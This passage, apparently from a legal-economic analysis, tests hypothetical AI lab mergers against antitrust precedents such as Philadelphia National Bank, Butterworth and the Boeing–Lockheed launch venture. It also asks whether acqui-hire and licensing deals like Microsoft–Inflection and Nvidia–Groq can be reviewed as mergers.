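If the labs defended Deal 1 in court, both sides would cite earlier cases in which companies argued that some larger good justified a loss of competition. Judges have usually rejected that defence, even when they believed the good was real. The labs' best precedents are a Michigan hospital merger that a judge allowed in 1996 and a rocket venture that the FTC allowed in 2006 because the Department of Defense wanted it.

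### Benefits to the community

In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second- and third-largest commercial banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. The merged bank would have held at least 30% of the area's commercial banking. The banks said a larger bank could compete with New York's banks for big loans and would bring business to the city. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had approved the deal.

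The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway. Justice William Brennan wrote that a merger that may substantially lessen competition is not saved by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". He thought judges were ordinarily not competent to make that judgment, and that Congress had already made it by passing Section 7. The Court also refused to let stronger competition for big loans offset weaker competition for local customers. If such offsets were allowed, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader, which is roughly what Labs C and D would be asking to do in Deal 2.

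Labs A and B would say that preventing a catastrophe is a much better reason to merge than attracting business to Philadelphia. They would be right, but Brennan's argument doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. He argued that judges aren't equipped to weigh a benefit like a city's prosperity against competition, and they are no better equipped to weigh a two-percentage-point reduction in catastrophic risk.

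Congress found the ruling too strict for banks. Under the Bank Merger Act of 1966, a bank merger that harms competition can go ahead if the harm is "clearly outweighed in the public interest" by the merger's effect in meeting the community's convenience and needs. Labs A and B would need a similar statute, but none exists for AI companies.

### Cheaper advertising, baby food and health insurance

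In *Procter & Gamble* (1967), the claimed benefit was that Procter could extend its volume discounts on advertising to Clorox. The Supreme Court said that Congress knew some mergers would save money and had still chosen to protect competition. Justice John Harlan agreed with the result but would have considered savings that the companies could prove. He thought these discounts might move money from broadcasters to Procter without saving any resources.

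Lower courts have since become more willing to look at evidence of efficiencies. In *FTC v. Heinz* (2001), Heinz and Beech-Nut, the second- and third-largest makers of jarred baby food, wanted to merge to compete with Gerber, which had 65% of the market. Heinz had a modern factory running well below capacity, and Beech-Nut had better recipes and an old factory. The companies said that moving Beech-Nut's production to Heinz's factory would cut Beech-Nut's processing costs by 43%. The trial judge was persuaded, but the federal appeals court in Washington was not. It said that a merger in such a concentrated market required "extraordinary efficiencies", that processing was only part of the cost of making the food, and that Heinz could have developed better recipes with its own money.

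Deal 2 closely resembles *Heinz*, because Labs C and D would also say they were combining to challenge stronger rivals. The ruling would hurt Deal 1 too, because the court wanted more than "mere speculation and promises about post-merger behavior", and a promise to test models for eight weeks instead of three is that kind of promise.

Anthem and Cigna, two of the largest American health insurers, made a stronger claim. They said their $54 billion merger would save customers $2.4 billion a year in medical costs, mostly by giving Cigna's customers the lower rates that Anthem had negotiated with doctors and hospitals. The same appeals court ruled against them by two votes to one in *United States v. Anthem* (2017). The majority doubted that efficiencies could excuse an otherwise illegal merger under *Procter & Gamble*, but didn't need to decide the question, because the companies had not shown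 that the savings were verifiable or required the merger. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, dissented because he thought the savings were real and would reach customers.

Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, so the labs might hope for a more sympathetic hearing there. But he counted lower costs for customers in the market where the merger reduced competition, so his reasoning wouldn't help the labs much unless they could show that their own customers would be better off overall.

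### Better care from a larger hospital

None of those companies claimed to make anyone safer. St. Luke's, a nonprofit hospital system in Idaho, came closer to that claim. In 2012 it bought the Saltzer Medical Group in Nampa and then employed nearly 80% of the town's primary care doctors for adults. It said that a single team with shared electronic records could coordinate care better and move away from charging for each service.

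The trial judge believed much of this. He found that St. Luke's had acted mainly to improve patients' health and would probably succeed, and he praised it for trying. He still ordered it to give up the practice, because it could get the benefit without owning it. Independent doctors could also use electronic records and work in teams. The appeals court upheld the order in 2015, in the ruling the Agencies now quote in the Guidelines.

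Even if a judge found that Labs A and B sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe, the labs could lose as the hospital did, because the judge might ask why two separate labs couldn't share test results. The labs would need a stronger answer than the hospital's. They might have one for slower releases, which could require a lab to give up the chance to launch first, whereas sharing records doesn't.

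### The hospitals that promised to behave

The labs would most like a judge to follow *FTC v. Butterworth Health Corp.* (1996). Butterworth and Blodgett, the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, were nonprofits. The FTC showed that the merged hospital would provide well over half of some kinds of inpatient care. Judge David McKeague agreed that this made a prima facie case but refused to stop the merger.

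He had several reasons. The economist William Lynk presented research suggesting that nonprofit hospitals with market power did not charge more. Local business leaders sat on the hospitals' boards, and their companies paid for employees' care, so they had little to gain from higher prices. The judge also accepted that the merger would save more than $100 million. Finally, the hospitals promised in a "Community Commitment" to freeze their list prices and their rates for managed care plans, limit their profit margins, serve people who couldn't pay, and keep community representatives on the board. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1997.

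The merged hospital became Spectrum Health. The merger outlasted the price promises, which had an end date. Spectrum kept growing, and in 2022 it merged with Beaumont Health, a large system in the Detroit area, to form what is now Corewell Health, with 22 hospitals. By then, the local board that had reassured the judge was running a much larger business, though that growth doesn't prove that patients in Grand Rapids paid more than they would have with two competing hospitals.

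Other economists reworked Lynk's analysis in the late 1990s and did not find the same reassuring result. In 2007 the FTC concluded that a merger of nonprofit hospitals in Chicago's northern suburbs had led to substantial price increases. Courts have since given nonprofit status little weight, and some were sceptical even before *Butterworth*. In *United States v. Rockford Memorial* (1990), Judge Richard Posner said he knew of no evidence that nonprofit suppliers compete harder than for-profit ones.

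A lab with a mission could still try the argument. Some labs, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty, which weakens it. Nonprofit control is somewhat stronger because a state attorney general can step in, but directors who sincerely pursue a mission still have wide discretion.

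A bigger difficulty is that Butterworth's directors promised not to use the merged hospital's market power, while a merged lab's directors would be promising to use theirs to release models more slowly than competition would allow. Trusting that promise would make a judge more certain that customers would wait longer for new models.

The labs could add a *Butterworth*-style price commitment, which would reduce the harm from higher prices. But a promise to keep improving the models as fast as before would remove most of the safety benefit.

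### Agreements to compete less

Three Supreme Court cases deal more directly with the idea that competition is dangerous. They concern agreements between separate competitors.

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and make buildings and bridges less safe. This is the racing argument applied to construction, and it is plausible. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court accepted that competition might sometimes have bad effects, but said judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad. An agreement's defenders have to show that it helps competition, or at least doesn't harm it much.

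In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists defended their agreement not to send X-rays to insurers as a way to protect quality of care. The insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would refuse treatment that patients needed. The Court replied that this amounted to saying customers would make dangerous choices if they had the information they wanted. It also found no evidence that the practice had protected anyone. Labs that jointly kept a model from customers for the customers' own good would face the first objection. Evidence that the model was dangerous would help them answer the second.

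In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA, which runs American college sports, sought lenient treatment for its limits on what colleges could give athletes, partly on the ground that it served educational goals. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, saying it had regularly turned down companies and associations that wanted special treatment because their restraints served "uniquely important social objectives". But it still treated some justifications as relevant. The NCAA also argued that fans preferred to watch amateurs, which is a claim about what customers want. The lower courts took that claim seriously and left some limits on pay in place.

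An agreement on common testing standards would therefore be easier to defend if it made customers more willing to buy AI.

These decisions apply to Deal 1 only by analogy, because they interpret a different law. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, judges usually ask whether an agreement is unreasonable on balance, whereas a reasonable probability of harm is enough under Section 7. The engineers and dentists also gave up rivalry without combining anything, while a merger puts staff, factories and computing power under one owner and can produce benefits unrelated to reduced competition. Labs A and B could fairly argue that pooling their safety researchers is very different from banning discussion of fees.

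The labs' slower releases resemble it much more closely, and a judge would probably apply the Court's answer to that part of the case.

### The rocket merger that the Pentagon wanted

The United Launch Alliance (ULA) is the strongest precedent for the labs, because the FTC allowed a merger to monopoly on security grounds. Boeing, with its Delta rockets, and Lockheed Martin, with its Atlas rockets, were the only companies launching medium and heavy satellites for the US government. In May 2005 they announced a joint venture to combine these businesses. They promised to save the government $100 million to $150 million a year and to make launches more reliable.

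FTC staff opposed the joint venture. In *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, Moiseyev (2006), an FTC merger official, told the Pentagon that the deal would probably violate Section 7 "absent countervailing public interest considerations". He expected it to create a durable monopoly. He also doubted that the government would get much of the savings once it had no other supplier, even though it could audit the costs.

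The Department of Defense (2006) partly agreed with this. In its letter to the FTC, it accepted that, on the most negative view, the venture would almost certainly harm competition and raise prices in the long run, and it said the cost savings were not enough to justify this harm. It still wanted the venture because reliability would improve.

The argument was that two workforces were sharing too few launches for either to get enough practice. The commercial market had collapsed, and government policy required two separate families of rockets so that one could keep flying if the other failed. Launch records from 1973 to 2003 for two earlier rockets showed that failures became less likely as the launch rate rose, and the department considered the current rates too low. With the workforces combined, one team would build and launch both families.

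The department also gave an example of the drawbacks of having separate companies. Boeing solved a battery design problem on the Delta IV by using batteries that Lockheed had developed, but contract issues between the two companies delayed the solution by more than two months.

Kovacic (2020), in *Competition Policy Retrospective*, illustrates the value of reliability with an increase in the launch success rate from 95% to 98%. If each rocket carried a satellite costing about $1 billion, that increase would save an average of $30 million per launch, not counting the military harm from a missing satellite.

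### Why the FTC agreed

The commissioners accepted the deal 5–0 in October 2006. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) described the result as a monopoly and predicted significant harm to competition. But it also said that the greater reliability could count as an efficiency in these "unique circumstances", and that the FTC had given great weight to the Pentagon's position.

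The commissioners had different reasons for allowing the deal. William Kovacic, one of the five, denied that the FTC had stepped outside ordinary merger analysis. In the *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (2007), which two colleagues joined, he argued that the FTC should judge national security claims by their effects on price, quality and innovation, as in any other industry. On this view, the FTC allowed the deal because more practice would make the launches better.

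In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) wrote that on competition grounds alone she would have had "no choice but to vote for a Commission challenge". She deferred to the Pentagon because she felt unable to second-guess it on national security, and she expected a judge to listen to it too.

Kovacic later admitted how much the Pentagon's position had limited the FTC. He and most of his colleagues thought a lawsuit would fail if the Pentagon testified for the companies. Even if the FTC had won, the Pentagon might have used its purchasing to choose a single supplier.

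The FTC's settlement did not try to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed. It dealt with three side effects:

- **Satellite makers:** ULA had to cooperate on equal terms with every maker of government satellites, including Northrop Grumman, which competed with its two parents.
- **New rocket companies:** when Boeing or Lockheed chose the rocket for a satellite, they had to give ULA's competitors equal consideration.
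- **Confidential information:** ULA and its parents could not share what they learned from other companies.

The Secretary of Defense would appoint a compliance officer with power to inspect the companies. Harbour called the arrangement "highly regulatory" and worried that the FTC was handing too much of its authority to another agency.

SpaceX, which had yet to reach orbit, objected to the settlement in its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006). One remedy it proposed was that ULA give up at least part of its government subsidies. The FTC (2007) replied that neither remedy SpaceX suggested was likely to make up for the lost competition.

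### What happened to reliability, prices and entry

By the end of July 2020, ULA had made 140 launches without a failure, according to Kovacic. That record is unlikely to be luck. If each launch had a 5% chance of failing, the probability of 140 straight successes would be less than 0.1%, and even at 2% it would be about 6%.

But the record doesn't show that the merger caused the success. Kovacic, who voted for the deal, says no one can know how two separate companies would have compared. He also reports that the Boeing and Lockheed teams stayed largely apart for years and kept duplicate managers, which makes it harder to credit the success to combining them. He now thinks the FTC should have been more sceptical about how quickly fierce rivals could work together. Labs A and B would have the same problem, and in the race model the whole safety benefit disappears if researchers leave and the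 merged lab loses ground.

The results on price were worse. Chaplain (2014), an auditor at the Government Accountability Office, testified to Congress in *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* that the Pentagon had put successful missions ahead of cost control. By 2010 officials were predicting that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate. Aviation Week's *Massive EELV Cost Growth Detailed In Report To Congress* reported that the cost per unit had risen to 58.4% above the original projection, which triggered a mandatory review.

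The monopoly probably isn't the whole explanation. Costs had risen before the merger because the expected commercial customers never came, and officials also blamed the practice of buying rockets one at a time. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*, the cost overrun prompted Pentagon officials to seek other launch providers, including SpaceX.

In 2008 SpaceX reached orbit and won a $1.6 billion NASA contract to supply the International Space Station. It sued the Air Force in 2014 over launches awarded to ULA without competition, and in 2016 it ended ULA's hold on military launches. Kovacic reports that SpaceX's first Air Force contract was for $83 million, about 40% below what ULA had been charging. By 2017 ULA had cut the price of its Atlas V by about a third.

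ULA is now a smaller supplier than SpaceX. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, expects to give SpaceX 28 missions from its latest round of awards, ULA 19 and the newcomer Blue Origin seven. For 2026, SpaceX won five missions worth $714 million and ULA won two worth $428 million, according to Payload's *SpaceX Wins the Bulk of Space Force's 2026 Launch Contracts*. That is about $143 million per mission for SpaceX and $214 million for ULA, although the missions differ.

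Kovacic considers the FTC's decision sound in hindsight, but allows for a less flattering view, that the agency had no other choice. The competition that rescued the government came from a company the FTC had publicly called unlikely to undo the harm, and it took ten years and a great deal of public money to develop. After a merger of AI labs, a new competitor might not emerge.

### When the Pentagon says no

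ULA was one of several mergers that would have left the military with a single supplier of something important. Kovacic recounts their outcomes, which closely followed the Pentagon's position.

| Deal | The Pentagon's position | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olin and Alliant Techsystems, tank ammunition, 1992 | An Army official could say only that the Army had no objection | A judge blocked it |
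| General Dynamics and Newport News, submarines, 2001 | Opposed | The DOJ sued, and the deal failed |
| Boeing and Lockheed Martin, launches, 2006 | Supported in writing | The FTC allowed it with conditions |
| Aerojet and Rocketdyne, missile and rocket propulsion, 2013 | Supported | The FTC allowed it |

The Pentagon explained in its letter about ULA why it had treated the submarine deal differently. Combining the two shipyards might also have pooled workers and know-how, but it would not have improved a critical factor in shipbuilding the way more frequent launches improved reliability. The department wanted a specific mechanism by which a merger would help, not just a general appeal to security.

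The FTC also weighs the Pentagon's advice in its own analysis. In December 2021 the Department of Defense sent the agency its assessment of Lockheed's plan to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne. The following month the FTC voted 4–0 to challenge the deal, alleging that Lockheed would use Aerojet to harm competing defence contractors.

### Could a lab merger match the rocket deal?

In the deals that went through, buyers who would suffer from higher prices supported the merger or helped to run the merging companies. The parties could also explain how the benefit would arise, and someone monitored them afterwards. ULA had all of this as well as a shrinking market, but Deal 1 has little of it.

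| | United Launch Alliance | Deal 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the loss of competition | Mainly the US government | 100 million customers |
| How safety improves | Each team gets more practice | The labs release models more slowly |
| Evidence | Thirty years of launch records | Race models and the labs' own records |
| Demand | Too low to keep two teams proficient | High enough to support several labs |
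| Oversight | Audited costs and a compliance officer | None, unless a settlement creates it |

The first row matters most. The Pentagon could choose to pay more for reliable launches because it was spending its own budget. It couldn't make that choice for a hospital or a software company that buys AI models, and no other customer could represent as much of the AI market as the Pentagon did of the launch market.

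The second row is a problem even for Kovacic's narrower reasoning. ULA promised a better product through more launches, which helped both safety and the customer. In Deal 1, only the half-point from shared safety work resembles this, because the rest comes from giving customers new models later.

If a national security agency nevertheless wrote to the FTC that a merged A and B would be safer, the letter would carry weight, especially if the agency had tested both labs' models and could say what each lab had missed. If the agency wrote only a single paragraph saying that racing is dangerous, the letter would resemble the Army's weak testimony in 1992. Under *Philadelphia National Bank*, a regulator's approval also wouldn't settle the question.

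The Pentagon also might not want to write it, because as a buyer it benefits from having two labs. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the government could sign with OpenAI instead. If the two had been one company, the government might have had to accept the restrictions or use a weaker model.

The deal most like ULA would be much smaller than Deal 1. Labs A and B could form a joint venture to build models only for classified government work, if they were the only two suppliers able to do it and there was too little work to keep two specialist teams in practice. The government would then be the main customer, could demand the test records, and could judge whether the benefit was worth the price. Boeing and Lockheed similarly combined their launch businesses but kept competing over satellites and fighter aircraft. Labs A and B would also keep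 competing for all other customers, so the race they wanted to slow would continue.

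## Assess deals that hire the team and license the models

Lab A could try to avoid the merger rules altogether. In Deal 4, it hires Lab E's team and licenses Lab E's models, while Lab E's shareholders keep the company. Large technology companies made at least six prominent deals like this with AI startups between March 2024 and December 2025.

### How the deal works

Acqui-hiring began as a way to salvage something from failed startups by buying their assets and hiring their staff. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* describes how it became a structure for deals worth billions, in which the buyer formally acquires nothing and the startup keeps its technology but is often left as little more than a shell.

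The buyer pays a large fee for a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the startup free to license the same technology to others. The buyer also offers jobs to the founders and most of the important staff, and the startup typically agrees not to sue over their departure. The startup then passes much of the fee to its shareholders, who include its investors and many employees. The remaining company can carry on, sell itself to another buyer or close.

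Suppose that in Deal 4 Lab A pays Lab E $8 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hires 140 of its 150 researchers. Lab E already had $3 billion, so it now has $11 billion. It pays $10 billion to its shareholders and keeps $1 billion and ten researchers. If Lab A had instead bought the whole company for $11 billion, as in Deal 3, it would have received Lab E's $3 billion in cash, so the net price would also have been $8 billion. Before tax, the shareholders do equally well either way. But in Deal 4 Lab A gives up control over who else may use the models.

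Lab A might choose this structure for reasons unrelated to the Agencies. It doesn't inherit Lab E's lawsuits, debts or unwanted contracts, and the researchers can start work within days.

### Does Lab A have to file?

Lab A wouldn't have to make an HSR filing, but that doesn't settle whether the deal is lawful. The filing rules cover purchases of voting shares, assets and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses. The FTC office that administers them has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for this purpose, and hiring people doesn't count either, as Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?* explains. The price doesn't change this, even at $8 billion, which is about 60 times the filing threshold.

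If Lab A wanted to be the only company allowed to use the models, it would probably have to file, because the Agencies have long treated some exclusive licences as asset purchases. In 2013 the FTC wrote a rule for exclusive drug licences, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015.

The filing rules also have an anti-avoidance provision, Rule 801.90, which tells the Agencies to disregard any device meant to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. The government has used it only occasionally. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought shares in the American company Koppers to just below the filing threshold, and a partnership it had set up with two financial institutions bought more. Beazer later acquired its partners' shares, and in 1992 it paid a $760,000 penalty. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share in Toshiba's medical business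 and options that it exercised only after clearance. Canon and Toshiba later paid penalties of $2.5 million each.

Edwards, the heart-valve company, paid Genesis MedTech about $117 million for JC Medical when the filing threshold was $119.5 million, and also committed to invest $25 million in Genesis. In a November 2026 case, the government alleged that the investment was partly a payment for JC Medical, so the companies should have filed. According to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, Edwards will pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, a record for failing to file. Both deny breaking the law.

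Unlike Canon and Beazer, which ended up owning the businesses they had claimed not to be buying yet, Lab A would never own Lab E. Mondaq's article on avoidance argues that these deals shouldn't breach the rule unless there is subterfuge and the structure lacks economic substance. That seems right for a deal that leaves a working company behind. If Lab E planned to close a month later, its freedom to license the models to others would be worth very little, so the argument would be much weaker.

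The Agencies would look for an early draft of the deal in which Lab A bought Lab E outright, and for messages explaining why Lab A changed its mind. A message saying that a merger review would take a year would hurt Lab A, while one about a pending lawsuit against Lab E would help it. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* advises companies to consider recording why they decided not to file.

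Even if the Agencies proved avoidance, the penalty would be small. The 2025 maximum of about $53,000 a day comes to roughly $19 million over a year, a quarter of one percent of what Lab A paid.

### Can Section 7 reach it anyway?

The Agencies can investigate and challenge a deal even if nobody had to report it. Under Section 7 they would have to show that Lab A acquired at least "any part of the assets" of Lab E, and "assets" can cover more here than in the filing rules. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court in New York applied Section 7 to a licence to distribute another studio's films to television stations, saying that a company can acquire assets by purchase, lease or licence. In December 2023 the FTC sued to stop the drugmaker Sanofi from licensing an experimental treatment for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder for which Sanofi already sold the main treatments.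 Sanofi dropped the deal before a judge ruled.

Unlike those licences, Lab A's is not exclusive. A court would call the licence an asset more readily than any other part of Deal 4, but the licence does little harm on its own because Lab E may sell the same one to Lab C. Most of the harm comes from hiring the researchers, and a court would be reluctant to call that an acquisition because a company doesn't own its employees.

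The government would answer that Lab A made a single bargain, and that a judge should assess the licence, the hiring and the payment together. Lab E's promise not to sue would support this argument, because the company does own its trade secrets and any contracts that restrict its staff, and it was paid to give up the right to enforce them. When Microsoft made its deal with the AI startup Inflection, press reports put the price at about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of claims over the hiring.

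No American court appears to have decided whether hiring a lab's team and licensing its models counts as an acquisition. The government could also rely on other statutes, including Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, which don't require an acquisition. The Justice Department's *Overview* of the Guidelines lists both sections among the laws the Agencies enforce.

### The six deals

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden listed the best-known deals in a letter to the heads of the Agencies on 4 February 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The letter gives no price for Adept or Character.AI, so those two figures come from press reports at the time.

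| Deal | Date | Reported price | Who moved | US inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Most of the staff | FTC investigation |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | The co-founders and some staff | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both co-founders and about 30 staff | DOJ investigation |
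| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | Over $14 billion, for a 49% stake | The chief executive and other senior staff | None known |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | None known |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | The founder, the president and core engineers | DOJ investigation |

By late 2026 none of these inquiries appeared to have produced a public complaint or settlement. An inquiry can end without an announcement, so this doesn't show that the Agencies approved the deals.

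The companies left behind have fared very differently. Cognition, another maker of coding software, bought the rest of Windsurf within days. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment. By December, one of its investors was comparing it to a "gutted fish". Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, still sells cloud computing. In August 2026 it announced it was raising $350 million, and Nvidia planned to take part, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

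If the company left behind still sells something, that supports the buyer's case, but what it sells also matters. Groq can run a cloud service on chips it has already designed. It is much less certain that Groq can design the next generation of chips, where it would have competed with Nvidia, without its founder and core engineers. The senators made this point in a second letter, sent to Nvidia in March, arguing that other companies would gain less from licensing Groq's technology once the people improving it had left.

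### What European authorities decided

American courts haven't decided whether hiring a lab's team and licensing its models can count as a merger, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has. In September 2024 it decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, because Microsoft had taken on almost the whole team, with its know-how, and had access to the technology the team had built. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and put little pressure on its competitors.

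The decision would be only partly persuasive in an American court. The British test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and part of a business's activities can count as an enterprise, so the CMA didn't have to decide whether employees are assets. Still, the decision shows that an authority can review such a deal without assuming it is harmful.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office agreed in November 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger in substance, but it couldn't review the deal because Inflection had not done enough business in Germany.

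The European Commission also considered it a merger. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in the Illumina case that countries can't refer mergers they have no power to review. The Commission closed the matter in September 2024. WilmerHale reports that in August 2025 the Commission's outgoing antitrust head was encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires that fall below the EU's thresholds. Under the Illumina ruling, they can do so only if their own law lets them review the deal.

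Deal 4 would also be hard to catch this way in a country that only reviews deals above a certain turnover, because Lab E has no sales anywhere.

### American enforcement in 2026

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January that the agency was starting to look closely at acqui-hires, including whether companies should have reported them and whether some were structured to avoid the filing rules. He doubted that the FTC could write one rule to fit every case but said it might issue guidance within months. Mark Meador, the other commissioner, worried that firms might hire people mainly to keep them away from competitors and called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". Omeed Assefi, then running the DOJ's Antitrust Division, called acqui-hires a "red flag".

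On 25 March, in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the Agencies said they had seen an increase in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor. These include licences combined with acqui-hires that leave the startup "intact but not competitively viable". The Agencies asked whether the filing rules adequately capture such deals, and took comments until 26 May.

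Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026) reports that the FTC later told a court it expected to propose a new rule by the end of 2026. No proposal had appeared when the National Law Review article came out in November. The appeal of a Texas judge's decision to set aside the filing form was on hold until 31 December. Washington and Colorado now require companies to send copies of their federal filings to the state attorney general, but those states receive no copy when a deal has no federal filing.

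The inquiry into Nvidia is the most advanced one known. On 9 September the New York Times reported that the DOJ was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny in the Groq deal. The DOJ had opened the investigation shortly after the deal and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The Times's two anonymous sources said that the DOJ might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't make it undo the deal, and that it might find no wrongdoing. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* puts the price of the deal at $17 billion, while the senators give $20 billion.

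A fine over Deal 4 would show only that the government thought Nvidia should have filed. If Nvidia agreed to pay, no judge would have to rule on whether it was required to file. Lab A couldn't learn from the fine whether hiring a team can violate Section 7.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the senators who wrote the letters will find it easier to hold hearings and demand documents, but they can't order the Agencies to sue.

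### The case for leaving these deals alone

People are free to change jobs, and merger law shouldn't make them ask permission. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. The FTC itself tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a court set the rule aside and the agency abandoned its appeal. If Lab A had to wait for a merger review before hiring Lab E's researchers, the researchers might spend months at a company they wanted to leave. When the Groq inquiry became public, Nvidia similarly argued that the law protects the right of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams.

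This is a strong argument when researchers resign one by one. Their employer can then offer them more money, hire replacements, or sue if they take its secrets. In Deal 4, Lab A pays Lab E $8 billion and Lab E does none of those things. A review could suspend the licence and the payment without stopping anybody from resigning. Some researchers might lose money, because their shares pay out only if the deal goes ahead, but they could still leave.

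The benefits also go mainly to the people the buyer wants to hire. The employees Scale AI dismissed soon after Meta invested gained no freedom from the deal.

Investors have a different objection. They fund startups partly because a large company might buy them. Suppose a new lab needs $1 billion. It has a 5% chance of becoming an independent company worth $10 billion and a 25% chance of a sale or reverse acqui-hire for $2 billion. Each possibility is worth $500 million on average, so the investment just breaks even. If the Agencies stopped half of those deals and the startups then had no value, the average return would fall to $750 million, so nobody would fund the lab and there would be one less potential competitor.

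That calculation assumes that a startup without its preferred buyer is worthless. If a smaller competitor would pay $1.2 billion instead, the average return would be $900 million. The lab would still be a losing investment, but only slightly.

The high price can itself reflect harm to competition. Nvidia paid two to three times Groq's last valuation of about $7 billion. Nvidia may have had better uses for the technology, but a dominant company can also afford to pay more because removing a threat protects its existing profits. Investors have no good claim to that part of the price.

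The hardest objection is practical. Companies license software and hire one another's engineers every day, and Davis Polk (2026) warns that the Agencies would struggle to define reportable acqui-hires and licences without catching a large volume of ordinary business. If the Agencies required a filing whenever a licence cost more than $133.9 million and at least half of the licensor's technical staff moved to the buyer within 90 days, they would catch Deal 4 and probably Inflection. They might miss Character.AI, where about 30 of roughly 130 employees moved, and future buyers could avoid filing by hiring only 49% of the technical staff. A lower percentage would catch more genuine deals, but also more unrelated licences and hires that happened to coincide.

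### Deal 4 under Guideline 4

If a court accepted that Deal 4 was an acquisition, the Agencies would analyse it much as they would Deal 3. They would ask how likely Lab E was to start selling its models, and how much the deal reduced that chance. Lab A would point out that Lab E still exists and still owns its models. The government would reply that Lab E needs $2 billion to train its next frontier model and has $1 billion and ten researchers left.

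The earlier estimate was a 46% chance that Lab E would enter, which would lower the HHI by 393 points, for an expected fall of 181 points. The table compares how much of that expected fall would be lost under different versions of the deal. The chances of entry after the deal are guesses.

| What happens to Lab E | Chance that it still enters | Expected fall in HHI that customers lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
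| Lab A buys it (Deal 3) | 0% | 181 points |
| It keeps ten researchers and $1 billion (Deal 4) | 5% | 161 points |
| It keeps half the team and $3 billion | 30% | 63 points |
| It loses only its 30 safety researchers | 40% | 24 points |

On these numbers, Deal 4 does almost 90% of the harm of Deal 3, although Lab A buys no company. If Lab E kept half its team and all its money, the harm would be about a third as large. So the Agencies should care less about the form of the deal than about what the remaining company can do. If investors were willing to put more money into it, that would be good evidence that it can still compete, unless, as with Groq, one of the investors is the company that took its staff.

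Hiring the team also moves researchers from one lab to another, which the HHI for sales doesn't measure. In the invented hiring market, Lab E has 3% of experienced frontier researchers, and almost all of them would move to Lab A, which has 20%. The HHI in that market would rise by about 111 points, compared with 120 in Deal 3.

### Deal 4 under Guidelines 6 and 8

Guideline 6 adds little to the case against Lab A, because a 35% share is weak evidence of dominance. It fits Nvidia better. The senators say Nvidia already dominates the market for chips that train AI models, and Groq's chips are for running them. If the Agencies accept that Nvidia is dominant, they could treat Groq as a nascent threat or argue that Nvidia was extending its position into a neighbouring market.

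If a dominant buyer's licence is non-exclusive, rivals can still get the technology, but the Agencies also worry about losing a firm that could help other rivals grow. Without its engineers, Lab E could give Lab C a copy of its current models but couldn't adapt them, fix their faults or build the next version. Frontier models lose value quickly, so the licence might be worth very little after a year.

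Under Guideline 8 the Agencies can examine a series of deals together. JD Supra quotes their concern about an "anticompetitive pattern or strategy of multiple acquisitions" in the same or related lines of business. They look at a firm's past conduct, including failed deals, and its future plans. Google made the Character.AI and Windsurf deals within twelve months. Three months before the Groq deal, Nvidia reportedly spent more than $900 million to hire the chief executive of Enfabrica, a networking chip maker, and license the company's technology.

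Suppose Lab A hired the teams of three of the small labs before approaching Lab E. Buying those labs would have raised the HHI by 216 points in total. Hiring only their teams leaves the HHI unchanged on the day of each deal, because the labs keep their customers. Those customers may move to other labs later as the old models fall behind. A reviewer who looks at one deal at a time could miss all of this.

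Guideline 8 doesn't settle whether a deal to hire a team and license its models is an acquisition, though, because it concerns a series of acquisitions. If one such deal is not an acquisition, four of them are not a series of acquisitions. The Agencies could still use the earlier deals as evidence of what Lab A intended in its deal with Lab E.

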